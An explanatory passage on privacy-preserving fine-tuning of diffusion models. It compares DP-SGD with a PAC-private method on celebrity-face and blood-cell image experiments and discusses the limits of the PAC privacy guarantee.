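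Researchers now usually pretrain on public images and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, so that the network doesn't have to learn what images look like through the noise DP-SGD adds (*How to DP-fy Your Data*, 2025). For very small sets, even this isn't enough. In *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught Stable Diffusion the faces of 50 celebrities from 12 photographs each, adjusting only the numbers that represent one new word in the prompt. A face recognition network scored how closely the generated faces matched the real person.

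| ε | Similarity, DP-SGD | Similarity, PAC-private method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.103 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.195 |

Models trained with DP-SGD learned almost nothing about the faces, even at ε = 50, where the privacy guarantee is practically meaningless. This is partly because the guarantee limits how much a model can depend on any one photograph, and a model that reproduces a face from 12 photographs has to depend heavily on them. A hospital, by contrast, wants new scans that show what its patients have in common.

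A second experiment is closer to that aim. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on microscope images of blood cells, then trained a classifier only on the synthetic images and tested it on real ones. At ε = 50, the classifier's accuracy was 14.8% with DP-SGD and 30.2% with their own method. Guessing among the eight cell types would give 12.5%, and at ε = 3 both methods were close to that. Privacy isn't the only reason the scores are low, since 30.2% was near the result without any added noise.

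One method trains the model normally and adds noise once, at the end. It sets the amount of noise by repeating the training on random resamples of the data and measuring how much the learned parameters vary. This provides a guarantee called PAC privacy, which limits how much access to the model improves an attacker's chance of reconstructing a training image.

The settings in these experiments allow a large increase in an attacker's chance of success. At ε = 3, the matching limit would let it rise from 4.7% to 95.3%. Real attacks may succeed much less often, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a rise that large. PAC privacy also averages over the training sets that could have been drawn from the same source, whereas differential privacy has to hold for every training set and every image in it. A patient with a very unusual scan could therefore face a much higher risk than the average. The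 proof also assumes that the variation in the learned numbers is known exactly, but an estimate from resampling 12 photographs is likely to be rough.
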